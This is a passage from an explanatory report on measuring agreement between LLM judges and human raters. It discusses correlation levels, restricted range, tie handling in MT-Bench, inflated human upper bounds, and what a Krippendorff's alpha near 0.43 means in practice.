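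Whether the extra point matters depends on how the scores are used. If a summary needs a 3 to pass, two of the five pass on the person's scores and four pass on the judge's. The judge's average is also too high, at 3.2 instead of 2.2, which matters if someone compares it with a human average from another study. The extra point makes no difference when picking the best summary, or when comparing systems if the judge adds the same amount to each system's scores.

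A difference in spread has a similar effect. A judge that gives only 3s and 4s where people use the whole scale can order texts fairly well and still have a low alpha. In a large sample with a positive Pearson correlation, interval alpha equals that correlation if the two raters have the same average and spread, and is lower otherwise. A high rho with a low alpha therefore suggests that the judge uses the scale differently from people, which a researcher may be able to correct by adjusting the scores. If both are low, the judge and the people disagree about which texts are better, and adjusting the scores this way will not help.

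Judges do show offsets of this kind. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small open models with human ratings. Their rhos were fairly similar (0.26 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B), but LLaMA's scores were on average 23 points too high and Qwen's 9.5. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried two prompts with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301). Asking for a reason and then a score gave the best match with people overall, but those scores were far below the human ones. Scores from a multiple-choice prompt were closer to the human level.

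Even without a large offset, the choice of measure can make agreement on the same ratings look strong or weak. Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, had people and several models rate AI-written summaries of survey comments on a three-point scale. Between people and Claude 2.1, percent agreement was 79%, rho was 0.62, ordinal alpha was 0.60 and nominal alpha was 0.42. Since rho and ordinal alpha are close, Claude was probably not much more lenient or strict than the people. The lower nominal alpha suggests most of their disagreements were by only one point.

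### Restricted range

A correlation also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Suppose the judge's score is the human score plus a random error. If *s* is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the human scores and *e* is that of the errors, then

Pearson correlation = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

| Spread of human scores (*s*) | Size of judge's errors (*e*) | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
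| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The judge makes errors of the same size in every row. The correlation falls because the differences between the texts get smaller, so the same errors change the order more often. This effect, called restricted range, also lowers alpha, for the same reason that unbalanced labels do.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) contains a likely example. Three judges, including GPT-4o, scored whether two database entries refer to the same thing. GPT-4o's rho with the human scores was 0.893 over all pairs, but among the pairs that truly matched, the three judges' rhos were only 0.23 to 0.41. People had given all of these matching pairs high scores, which alone would lower a rank correlation. The prompts may also have biased the judges, and with only about 50 matching pairs, the study could not separate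 the two explanations.

Rank correlation is undefined when all the human scores are the same. *Beyond correlation* (2024) describes a set of ratings in which the median human score was 3 for every item. The judge's median matched the human one on about 80% of items, but alpha was −0.07.

Restricted range may partly explain a GPT-4 result that led Shen and colleagues to conclude that model judges become less reliable as summaries improve. They calculated the correlation between gpt-4-0314 and human experts separately for each of 12 SummEval systems. For relevance, better systems had lower correlations, with a rho of −0.96 between a system's quality and the judge's correlation with the experts. But a system with an average near 5 on a five-point scale usually has little variation in its scores, so its correlation would tend to be low even if GPT-4 judged good and bad summaries equally well.

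Restricted range should also lower ROUGE's correlations, but they showed no significant decline, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, they were much lower to begin with, so they had less room to fall.

Summarisation researchers had already encountered this problem with older measures. An earlier study had concluded that automatic measures disagree mainly about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, divided the score range into thirds. Tau between BERTScore and MoverScore was 0.66 over the full range, but 0.30 in the bottom third, 0.40 in the middle and 0.33 in the top. The drop came from the narrower range, since tau was no lower in the top third than in the bottom. They recommend comparing correlations only across ranges of equal width.

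Formulas can correct a correlation for restricted range, but the right one depends on how the sample was selected, as *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) explains for university admissions. A low correlation still shows that the judge ranks the texts in the sample poorly. If every system now writes good summaries, a judge with a correlation of 0.24 will rank them badly, even if it did well on SummEval's older and more varied systems.

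### Levels of correlation

Most validation datasets contain several texts for each source document and many texts from each system. This gives a researcher at least four ways to calculate a correlation from the same scores, and they can give very different answers. Here is an invented example with three systems and two articles:

| System | Article A: person | Article A: judge | Article B: person | Article B: judge |
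| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The judge is two points too generous on article A and two points too harsh on article B. The resulting rhos are:

| Level | Calculation | Rho |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | One correlation over all six summaries | −0.26 |
| Within document | One correlation per article, then the average | 1 |
| Within system | One correlation per system, then the average | −1 |
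| System | Average each system's scores, then correlate the averages | 1 |

The first three all compare single texts, so they are item-level correlations in the broad sense. Which one to use depends on the task. This judge is perfect for choosing the best of several summaries of one article, where the within-document value matters, but useless for filtering a mixed batch of summaries with one cut-off score, where the pooled value matters more.

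The differences can be large in real data too. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) rate whether chatbot replies were grounded in a given fact, with six replies for each of 60 conversations. The Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.311 when they pooled all the replies and 0.685 when they calculated it within each conversation and averaged the results.

Human and model ratings often correlate more strongly when they are averaged for each system than when they are compared text by text, because averaging partly cancels out noise. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of model judges rated how guarded chatbot answers were. The Pearson correlation between their ratings was 0.60 over 300 answers and 0.78 over the averages of the 25 chatbots.

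System-level values are also less stable because they rest on only a few points. Gao and colleagues repeatedly split datasets in half and checked whether both halves ranked 32 automatic measures, some of them GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o judges, in the same order. The average tau between the two rankings was 0.77 with pooled Pearson correlations and 0.49 with system-level rho. A stable pooled value can still be the wrong one for the question being studied, though. They also found that changing the level usually altered the ranking of the measures more than changing the coefficient.

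The names of the levels are not standard. Gao and colleagues call the within-system correlation "item level". Deutsch and colleagues call the within-document correlation "group-by-item", while Liu and colleagues call it "summary-level".

A reported rho is hard to interpret unless the study describes how it was calculated. For coherence on SummEval, Liu and colleagues report a rho of 0.582 for GPT-4, and Shen and colleagues report 0.427. Liu and colleagues calculated rho across 16 systems for each article and averaged the results, while Shen and colleagues calculated it over 1,200 pooled summaries from 12 systems. Because the studies differ in these ways as well as in their prompts, the gap between the two numbers doesn't show that either prompt is better.

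## How closely GPT-4 has matched human raters

Some studies have found that GPT-4 matches human raters, and others that it falls well short of them. Differences in prompts and datasets explain part of this disagreement. Much of the rest arises because some studies compared GPT-4 with older automatic measures, some with one other person, and some with the combined judgment of several people.

### G-Eval on summaries and dialogue

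Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval with other automatic measures. The model generated simple evaluation steps for its own prompt. For coherence, the steps are to find the article's main topic and key points, check that the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. The researchers identify the judge only as "GPT-4", without a dated version.

On SummEval, the published average rho between GPT-4 and the human ratings was 0.514, the highest of any measure tested. The results by quality were:

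| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |

GPT-4 is far ahead of ROUGE-L, but its lead over UniEval, a smaller model built to evaluate text, is 0.12 for relevance and less than 0.01 for coherence. With GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) as the judge, the same method does worse than UniEval on all four qualities, so the good results depend on the model as well as the prompt.

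Removing the self-written steps lowered rho by an average of only 0.016 across the four qualities, while removing the description, presumably the definition of the quality, lowered it by about 0.07.

Liu and colleagues also tested G-Eval on Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies that people had rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. GPT-4's rho ranged from 0.551 for groundedness to 0.631 for engagingness, with an average of 0.588. GPT-3.5 did almost as well, averaging 0.585. GPT-4's lead over UniEval was much larger in average rho (0.588 versus 0.417) than in average Pearson correlation (0.575 versus 0.552).

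The choice of model mattered more for checking facts. On QAGS, a dataset of human judgments about whether summaries are factually consistent with news articles, GPT-4's average rho was 0.611 and GPT-3.5's was 0.461. The summaries in one of the dataset's two parts reuse less of the article's wording. Rho for BARTScore, an older neural measure, was 0.159 on that part and 0.680 on the other. GPT-4's rho differed less, at 0.537 and 0.685.

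These results are good evidence that GPT-4 tracked human ratings better than earlier automatic measures did. They don't show whether it did as well as a person, because the comparison doesn't include a human rater.

### Other results on SummEval

Shen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was not ready to replace human raters of summaries, but the correlations they found between its scores and human ratings are not much lower than those from G-Eval. They used gpt-4-0314 and asked it for a one-sentence reason followed by a score.

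| Quality | Rho in G-Eval (GPT-4) | Rho in Shen and colleagues (gpt-4-0314) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.582 | 0.427 |
| Consistency | 0.507 | 0.556 |
| Fluency | 0.506 | 0.498 |
| Relevance | 0.547 | 0.448 |
| Average of the four | 0.536 | 0.482 |

GPT-4's correlation with human raters is highest for consistency in one study and nearly lowest for it in the other. The two studies calculated rho at different levels, which may explain part of each gap between their results. Still, a claim such as "GPT-4 is better at judging coherence than consistency" needs support from more than one study.

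Shen and colleagues base their negative verdict mostly on other tests. They checked whether GPT-4 preferred the same system as the experts in each of the 66 possible pairs of 12 systems. Averaged over the four qualities, it agreed with the experts in 56 pairs. In the 11 pairs where the experts' averages were closest, it agreed in only 6.75, while guessing would give 3.67. They also found that its correlation with the experts varied a lot from system to system and tended to be lower for better systems, although restricted range may explain some of that.

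These weaknesses matter to anyone comparing similar systems. But human raters also find close pairs hard, and the main results don't show how often one expert would have picked the same system as the other two. "Not yet human-level" is therefore a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports, though the advice to be careful with close pairs is sound.

A third test on SummEval, reported in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), found a lower average rho of 0.35 for GPT-4o. In their standard prompt, the researchers told the model not to explain its answer, and they limited replies to five tokens. About 13% of the replies contained no valid score, and the researchers replaced these with random ratings. That would lower a rho of 0.40 to roughly 0.35, so it accounts for some of the shortfall. When they prompted GPT-4o to reason before answering, the average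 was 0.45.

Averages on the same dataset range from 0.35 to 0.54 for models called GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A researcher who cites one of these figures to support a judge with a different prompt will probably get a different result.

### MT-Bench with and without ties

In Zheng and colleagues' best-known result, GPT-4 agreed with individual human experts on 85% of first-turn votes, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. Both figures exclude comparisons that either side called a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, that also counted as a tie.

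Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time on the first turn, and two people agreed 63% of the time. On the second turn, the figures were 66% and 67%.

The published percentages and vote counts are enough to work out roughly what happened in the first-turn comparisons:

| Outcome | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
| --- | --- | --- |
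| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both call a tie | 12% | 9% |
| One calls a tie, the other picks a winner | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

The two columns are very similar. Most disagreements were about whether one answer was better at all, and leaving out ties removes these. GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner in about 64% of comparisons, and "85% agreement" is how often they picked the same one in those comparisons.

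Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues ran a second test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and choose the better answer. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the users on 87% of votes and GPT-3.5 on 83%. With ties, the figures were 64% and 54%. GPT-3.5 changed its verdict more often when the order of the answers changed, so more of its verdicts counted as ties and were left out of the first comparison.

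The wide range of chatbots in MT-Bench may have raised the agreement between GPT-4 and people. They agreed on about 70% of non-tied votes for pairs of chatbots with similar win rates, and on nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. A test on six similar chatbots would probably give a figure much closer to 70% than to 85%.

The other is how the votes were collected. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed them GPT-4's verdict and explanation and let them change their vote. People called GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The paper doesn't state whether the agreement figures use the original or the changed votes. If they use the changed votes, the 66% agreement would have been about 48% before the changes.

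### One person or the majority

Even with clean votes, a judge that is no better than a typical person can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

Suppose that people split in the same proportion on every question, and that two of them agree 81% of the time. If *p* is the share who prefer the more popular answer, then

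*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.81, so *p* = 0.89

A judge that always picked the more popular answer would therefore agree with a randomly chosen person 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is a good result, higher than the 81% agreement between two people but lower than a judge with no errors of its own would score.

To deal with this problem, Zheng and colleagues also compared each vote with the majority of the human votes on the same question. This reverses the order:

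| Compared with | Ties | GPT-4 | A person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One other person | Left out | 85% | 81–82% |
| One other person | Counted | 66% | 63–67% |
| The human majority | Left out | 85% | 90–91% |
| The human majority | Counted | 67–68% | 81–83% |

(Where there are two numbers, they are for the two turns.)

GPT-4's results hardly change between the two halves of the table, but the results for people rise by 9 to 18 points. The likely reason is that each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Most questions in the dataset with more than one human vote have exactly two. If the two people agree, both match the majority. If they disagree, there is no majority, and the scoring rule gives each of them half a point. A person's score on these questions is then the rate of agreement plus half of the remainder:

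- First turn: 63% + 37%/2 = 81.5%
- Second turn: 67% + 33%/2 = 83.5%

Zheng and colleagues report 81% and 83%, so counting the person being scored as part of the majority explains nearly the whole rise. Without that person, the majority would usually be one other person, and the score would fall back to 63–67%, about the same as GPT-4's 67–68%.

### The reanalysis with Krippendorff's alpha

Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalysed MT-Bench in 2025 and concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. They used the GPT-4 verdicts that came with the dataset and kept the 761 comparisons with at least two human votes. They measured agreement with ordinal alpha, counting a tie as halfway between a win for one answer and a win for the other, and with accuracy against the majority human vote.

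| Compared with people | Accuracy | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other people | 0.827 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4 | 0.671 | 0.396 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.719 | 0.426 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that accuracy inflates agreement because it ignores chance. That is true of both figures, but the large accuracy gap between people and GPT-4 has another cause. Both figures are nearly the same as those Zheng and colleagues got against the majority with ties counted. Haldar and Hockenmaier don't state whether a person's own vote counts toward the majority, but 599 of their 761 comparisons have exactly two votes, and 0.827 is in the range that the calculation above gives if that vote is counted. The accuracy gap is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 is worse than a person.

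Alpha doesn't have this flaw, since it compares individual votes with each other. The remaining question is whether correcting for chance is enough to put GPT-4 behind. It lowers all the numbers, but it doesn't seem to change their order. The breakdown of first-turn outcomes gives a rough check. Count a tie against a winner as a difference of 1 and opposite winners as a difference of 2, square the differences, and assume that A and B win equally often. For GPT-4 and a person, 24% of all votes are ties, so

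*D*o = 0.24 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 = 0.64

*D*e = 2 × 0.76 = 1.52

alpha = 1 − 0.64/1.52 = 0.58

The same calculation for two people gives 0.52. On the second turn, the values are about 0.59 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for two people. GPT-4's values are therefore still slightly higher after the correction in Zheng and colleagues' data.

It isn't clear why the reanalysis found the opposite. The two studies used different selections of votes, since Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people on questions that only one person had judged. Sampling error may also explain some of the difference. Haldar and Hockenmaier give no intervals, but for yes/no labels, an alpha of 0.40 from 761 items would have a 95% interval of about ±0.06. A gap of 0.08 between two such values is at most suggestive of a real difference.

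GPT-4 can thus reasonably be described as either "as good as people" or "below people" on very similar data. Leaving out ties and comparing GPT-4 with one person at a time favours the first description, and using a majority that includes the person being scored favours the second. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 agreed with a graduate student about as often as another graduate student would, on questions where students often disagreed. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, did slightly better than GPT-4 on both measures.

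### GPT-4o on 20 datasets

MT-Bench and SummEval cover only two kinds of task. Bavaresco and colleagues compiled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already rated. They tested 11 models on it, giving them the original raters' instructions when these were available. They ran GPT-4o with the standard prompt in June 2024, when gpt-4o-2024-05-13 was the only version.

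For ratings in categories, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, and for ratings on a scale, with rho. GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28 and its average rho was 0.50. These averages hide a very wide range:

| Dataset | What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Human "upper bound" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar, natural | Which of two outputs follows an instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
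| QAGS | Whether a summary is factually consistent | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | As above, with wrong outputs designed to fool model judges | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Inferential strategies | Whether a logical argument is sound | Kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe-generation | Six qualities of generated recipes | Rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
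| Dailydialog | Whether a reply is plausible in a conversation | Rho | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Persona Chat | Four qualities of chatbot replies | Rho | 0.22 | 0.61 |

If each option in LLMBar is correct equally often, a kappa of 0.84 means that GPT-4o chose the right output 92% of the time. For the adversarial pairs, the figure would be 79%. A careful reader can check the answers to these questions against the instruction. The logic problems also have definite answers, but GPT-4o did much worse on them than the human raters, who agreed perfectly. So a judge can be unreliable even on questions with definite answers if it can't work those answers out.

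The worst results are partly due to how the models answered. In the DICES datasets, raters can mark a reply as safe, unsafe or unsure, and the models tended to avoid "safe". This alone can push kappa below zero if people consider most replies safe. On a medical safety dataset, GPT-4o gave a valid answer only 35% of the time, and random ratings replaced the rest, so its kappa of 0.01 mainly reflects its failure to answer. A researcher would quickly notice both problems in the judge's outputs and might be able to fix them with a different prompt or a less restrictive model.

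Results for the same dataset can also conflict. GPT-4's average rho on Topical-Chat was 0.588 in G-Eval, but GPT-4o's was 0.26 in JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4's correlation with human raters was highest for engagingness in G-Eval, while every model's correlation for that quality was low in JUDGE-BENCH. The two studies used different prompts and a somewhat different set of qualities. G-Eval also calculated the correlation for each turn of the dialogue, which can give much higher values than pooling all the replies.

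Bavaresco and colleagues tried prompting models to give their reasoning first. On three difficult datasets, they also tried adding examples (with smaller open models) and rewording the instructions. They found that each change helped in some cases and hurt in others. They recommend checking a judge against human ratings for each new task, which seems right given that one model's kappa can range from −0.24 to 0.84.

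Two open models matched or beat GPT-4o on some measures. Llama-3.1-70B had the same average kappa, 0.28, and Mixtral-8x22B had a rho of 0.54 on SummEval, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o.

### Experts, non-experts and machine-written text

On datasets with scaled ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models pick up easily, but they call this speculative.

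A simpler explanation is that the experts and the non-experts rated different things. GPT-4o's rho averages about 0.65 on the three datasets marked non-expert and 0.45 on the ten marked expert. In two of the non-expert datasets, raters judged whether a reply was plausible in a conversation, and the third covers news summaries. The expert datasets include translation, chains of reasoning and chatbot replies. But on SummEval, where both groups rated the same summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that their three open models generally agreed more with the experts than with the crowdworkers, especially on consistency and coherence.

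The models also matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text. Model judges mostly grade machine-written text, so a validation study on human writing may overstate their reliability. Bavaresco and colleagues see the gap as a sign that models favour machine-written text. But the tasks differ here, too. The human-written items include sentences from linguistics publications and transcripts of phone calls, while the machine-written ones include summaries, translations and recipes. A fair test of either effect would hold the task constant.

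### What the human upper bounds measure

Bavaresco and colleagues note that most model scores are well below the human upper bound. They estimated this bound by repeatedly drawing one person's ratings and correlating them with the combined ratings of everyone, including that person. As with the MT-Bench majority, including the person's own ratings inflates the result, and the effect is large with three raters.

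Suppose the ratings of any two people have a correlation of *r*, and all three people use the scale with the same spread. The correlation between one person and the average of all three is then

√((1 + 2*r*)/3)

If the raters don't agree at all, *r* is 0 and the "upper bound" is still 0.58, because each person's own rating makes up a third of the average. The formula can be compared with the published bounds for the five datasets that have three raters and a scale, using alpha between the raters as a rough stand-in for *r*:

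| Dataset | Alpha between people | Bound from the formula | Published bound | GPT-4o's rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German translation, 2020 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Persona Chat | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| NewsRoom summaries | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Chinese–English translation, 2020 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Topical Chat | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

The formula fits three of the datasets closely but gives values that are too high for the two chat datasets. In the last three rows, the published bound is about what three unrelated sets of ratings would produce, so it doesn't show how well a person can do the task.

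A better comparison would be with a new rater whose scores are not part of the average. If that rater's scores correlate with those of each of the other three raters at *r*, their correlation with the average of the three is *r*/√((1 + 2*r*)/3). For English–German translation, that is 0.61. GPT-4o's 0.63 is about what a fourth professional translator would get, though it is well below the published bound of 0.81.

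Even so, GPT-4o does worse than a human rater on some datasets. On Persona Chat, a new person would score about 0.44, twice GPT-4o's 0.22. DICES-990 has dozens of raters per item, so one person's vote barely affects the combined label, and the bound of 0.27 is a reasonable estimate for a human rater. GPT-4o scored far lower, at −0.24.

### Newer judges and different tasks

By 2026, researchers were using much stronger judges, for tasks that could be very different. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. GPT-5.6-Sol judged whether each response contained all of the reference answers, some of them, or none (or a wrong one). The judge had the reference answers in its prompt, so it mostly had to recognise the same fact in different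 words. A person can check its verdicts by making the same comparison.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 the less clear-cut task of judging whether a chatbot had acted on a need the user had only implied. In one conversation, the user has finished preparing for an event and mentions loading the car the next day. One reply wishes the user a safe drive, and another suggests packing the equipment in reverse order of installation. The judge gives a pass, partial pass or fail, using criteria that GPT-5.4 wrote before the chatbot replied.

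Harfi and colleagues also ran a human study on the type of help that comes after the user's task is complete. People preferred replies a model wrote after seeing the judging criteria over its usual replies in 80% of 144 comparisons without ties. This is good evidence that the criteria describe something people want, but the study did not measure how well GPT-5.4 agrees with people. That would require people to grade the same replies as pass, partial or fail.

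## What an alpha near 0.43 means in practice

Researchers describe alphas like those in the MT-Bench reanalysis (0.40 and 0.48) as anything from "moderate" agreement to unusable data. A value of 0.43 illustrates this because the two best-known conventions lead to opposite conclusions about it.

### Two conventions

Krippendorff's convention, which comes from content analysis, is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. Reidsma and Carletta recount in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that Krippendorff observed in 1980 that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8.

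This happens because random coding errors shrink correlations. If two variables have a true correlation of 0.50 and people code each with a reliability of 0.80, the measured correlation is about 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. With a reliability of 0.43 it is about 0.22, which a small study could easily miss. The shrinkage is gradual, with no sudden change at 0.80. Krippendorff was very tentative about the 0.667 limit at first, and later called 0.800 "a pretty low standard". ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-analysis program, gives his recommended sample sizes for minimum alphas of 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900.

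The word "moderate" comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They describe these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and wanted them only to keep their wording consistent while discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into four categories by how likely the patient was to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on the category for 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30.

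An alpha of 0.43 falls below Krippendorff's limits but counts as "moderate" under Landis and Koch because the two conventions have different purposes. Krippendorff's limits are for deciding whether to base conclusions on the data, while Landis and Koch's labels only describe the size of the number. The labels are for kappa, but for categories alpha is usually almost the same. Bedemariam and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, describing a kappa of 0.44 between people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "moderate agreement" and explaining that an alpha below 0.67 suggests low agreement.

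Neither convention accounts for how the ratings will be used. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives the better advice that what counts as good agreement depends on that use.

### Translating 0.43 into agreement and ordering

An alpha of 0.43 means that the observed disagreement is 57% of the disagreement expected by chance. How many items that amounts to depends on the labels. Suppose a judge and a person sort texts into two categories, and each of them uses the rarer label equally often:

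| Split between the labels | Agreement by chance | Agreement at alpha 0.43 | How often the other rater agrees when one uses the rarer label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 76% | 60% |
| 80/20 | 68% | 82% | 54% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 90% | 49% |

If 10% of the texts are bad, the raters agree on 90% of texts, but when one calls a text bad, the other agrees only about half the time.

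When there are more than two labels, similar coefficients can correspond to very different percentages of agreement. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rate chatbots' answers on a five-point scale, from strongly rejecting a restriction of rights to strongly endorsing it. To check the judge, two people also rated 100 of the answers. They gave the same score 56% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. In the study by Bedemariam and colleagues, people and Claude 2.1 agreed 79% of the time, but the nominal alpha was almost identical, at 0.42, because chance agreement was about 64%, compared with 23% between the two people in the human rights study.

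The two people in the human rights study were also within one point of each other on 95% of the answers, which kappa doesn't take into account. Interval alpha for the same ratings would probably be about 0.8, assuming they used the five scores about equally often and the few larger gaps were mostly two points. The ratings would then fall far below Krippendorff's limits when measured by kappa, but roughly meet the higher limit when measured by interval alpha.

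The kappa of 0.43 here measures agreement between the two human raters, not GPT-4.1's agreement with them. For GPT-4.1, Samway and colleagues report only that its score was two or more points away from either person's on 4 of the 100 answers.

For scores on a scale, 0.43 can also be turned into a statement about order. Suppose that both raters' scores roughly follow a bell curve with the same average and spread, so that interval alpha equals the Pearson correlation. The chance that the raters order a random pair of texts the same way is then

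1/2 + arcsin(0.43)/π = 0.64

where guessing would give 0.50. The judge does better on pairs that the person scores far apart, but not as much better as one might hope. If the person's scores for two texts are two standard deviations apart, the judge prefers the same text about 75% of the time. At three standard deviations, it does so about 84% of the time.

### Averaging several raters

Scores become more reliable when several people rate each text and the researcher uses the average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters who agree with each other at 0.43:

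reliability = *k* × 0.43 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.43)

| Raters per text | Reliability of their average |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.88 |

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average scores of two equally large groups of raters. With three raters, it is just above Krippendorff's lower limit, and reaching 0.80 takes six. A dataset with an alpha of 0.43 can therefore have quite reliable average scores if enough people rated each text.

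The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and that their errors are independent. Asking one judge six times breaks the second assumption, because the judge will repeat many of its mistakes. Suppose 43% of the variation in a judge's scores is shared with human raters, 47% is specific to the judge but the same in every run, and 10% changes from run to run.

Two runs of this judge have a correlation of 0.90. Averaging six runs removes most of the 10% of variance that differs between runs, but none of the 47% that repeats across runs and isn't shared with human raters. The judge's correlation with one person therefore rises only from 0.43 to 0.45. An average of six raters with independent errors would have a correlation of 0.59 with that person.

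Krippendorff makes the same distinction for human coders in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*. He treats one coder's consistency over time as weaker evidence than agreement between coders who work independently, and that agreement as weaker evidence than a match with a trusted standard, which researchers rarely have.

Combining different models is more promising. Ibrahim and colleagues used judges from three model families and asked each one about every message three times. They took each judge's most common answer and counted a behaviour as present if at least two of the three judges marked it. Repeating the questions removes some run-to-run noise. The vote between models can remove a mistake that one model makes every time, but only if the others don't share it.

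### Different disagreements with the same alpha

A single number can't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Suppose a judge and a person each pass or fail 100 answers. Here are two possible results:

| | Scattered disagreement | Lenient judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pass the answer | 36 | 36 |
| Both fail it | 36 | 36 |
| Only the judge passes it | 14 | 28 |
| Only the person passes it | 14 | 0 |
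| Judge's pass rate | 50% | 64% |
| Person's pass rate | 50% | 36% |
| Alpha | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Alpha is the same in both columns because it pools the ratings. The lenient judge may rank the answers as the person does but apply a lower standard, and a stricter prompt or a higher pass mark might fix that. Changing the pass mark won't help the other judge much, because its disagreements go both ways.

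With three or more labels, the trouble can lie in one distinction. Here is an invented confusion table, which counts how often each label from the judge coincides with each label from the person:

| Person's label | Judge: accurate | Judge: incomplete | Judge: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Nominal alpha is 0.44 again. The judge identifies every wrong answer and never labels an accurate or incomplete answer wrong, but it distinguishes accurate answers from incomplete ones no better than chance. A researcher who only needs to find wrong answers can merge those two labels, which raises alpha to 1, but the judge is useless for finding incomplete answers.

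One unusual rater can have a similar effect. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45 for all five obstetricians, but 0.75 without the one who calls 12 recordings abnormal. The others call between 6 and 9 abnormal. The sample is also very small, so the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67, or from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

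In pairwise comparisons, many disagreements are about ties. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people compare 120 pairs of chatbot answers. Alpha was 0.47 after they excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68 across pairs of raters.

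GPT-4's disagreements with people on MT-Bench look similar. In about 71% of the disagreements in the earlier breakdown of first-turn votes, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner.

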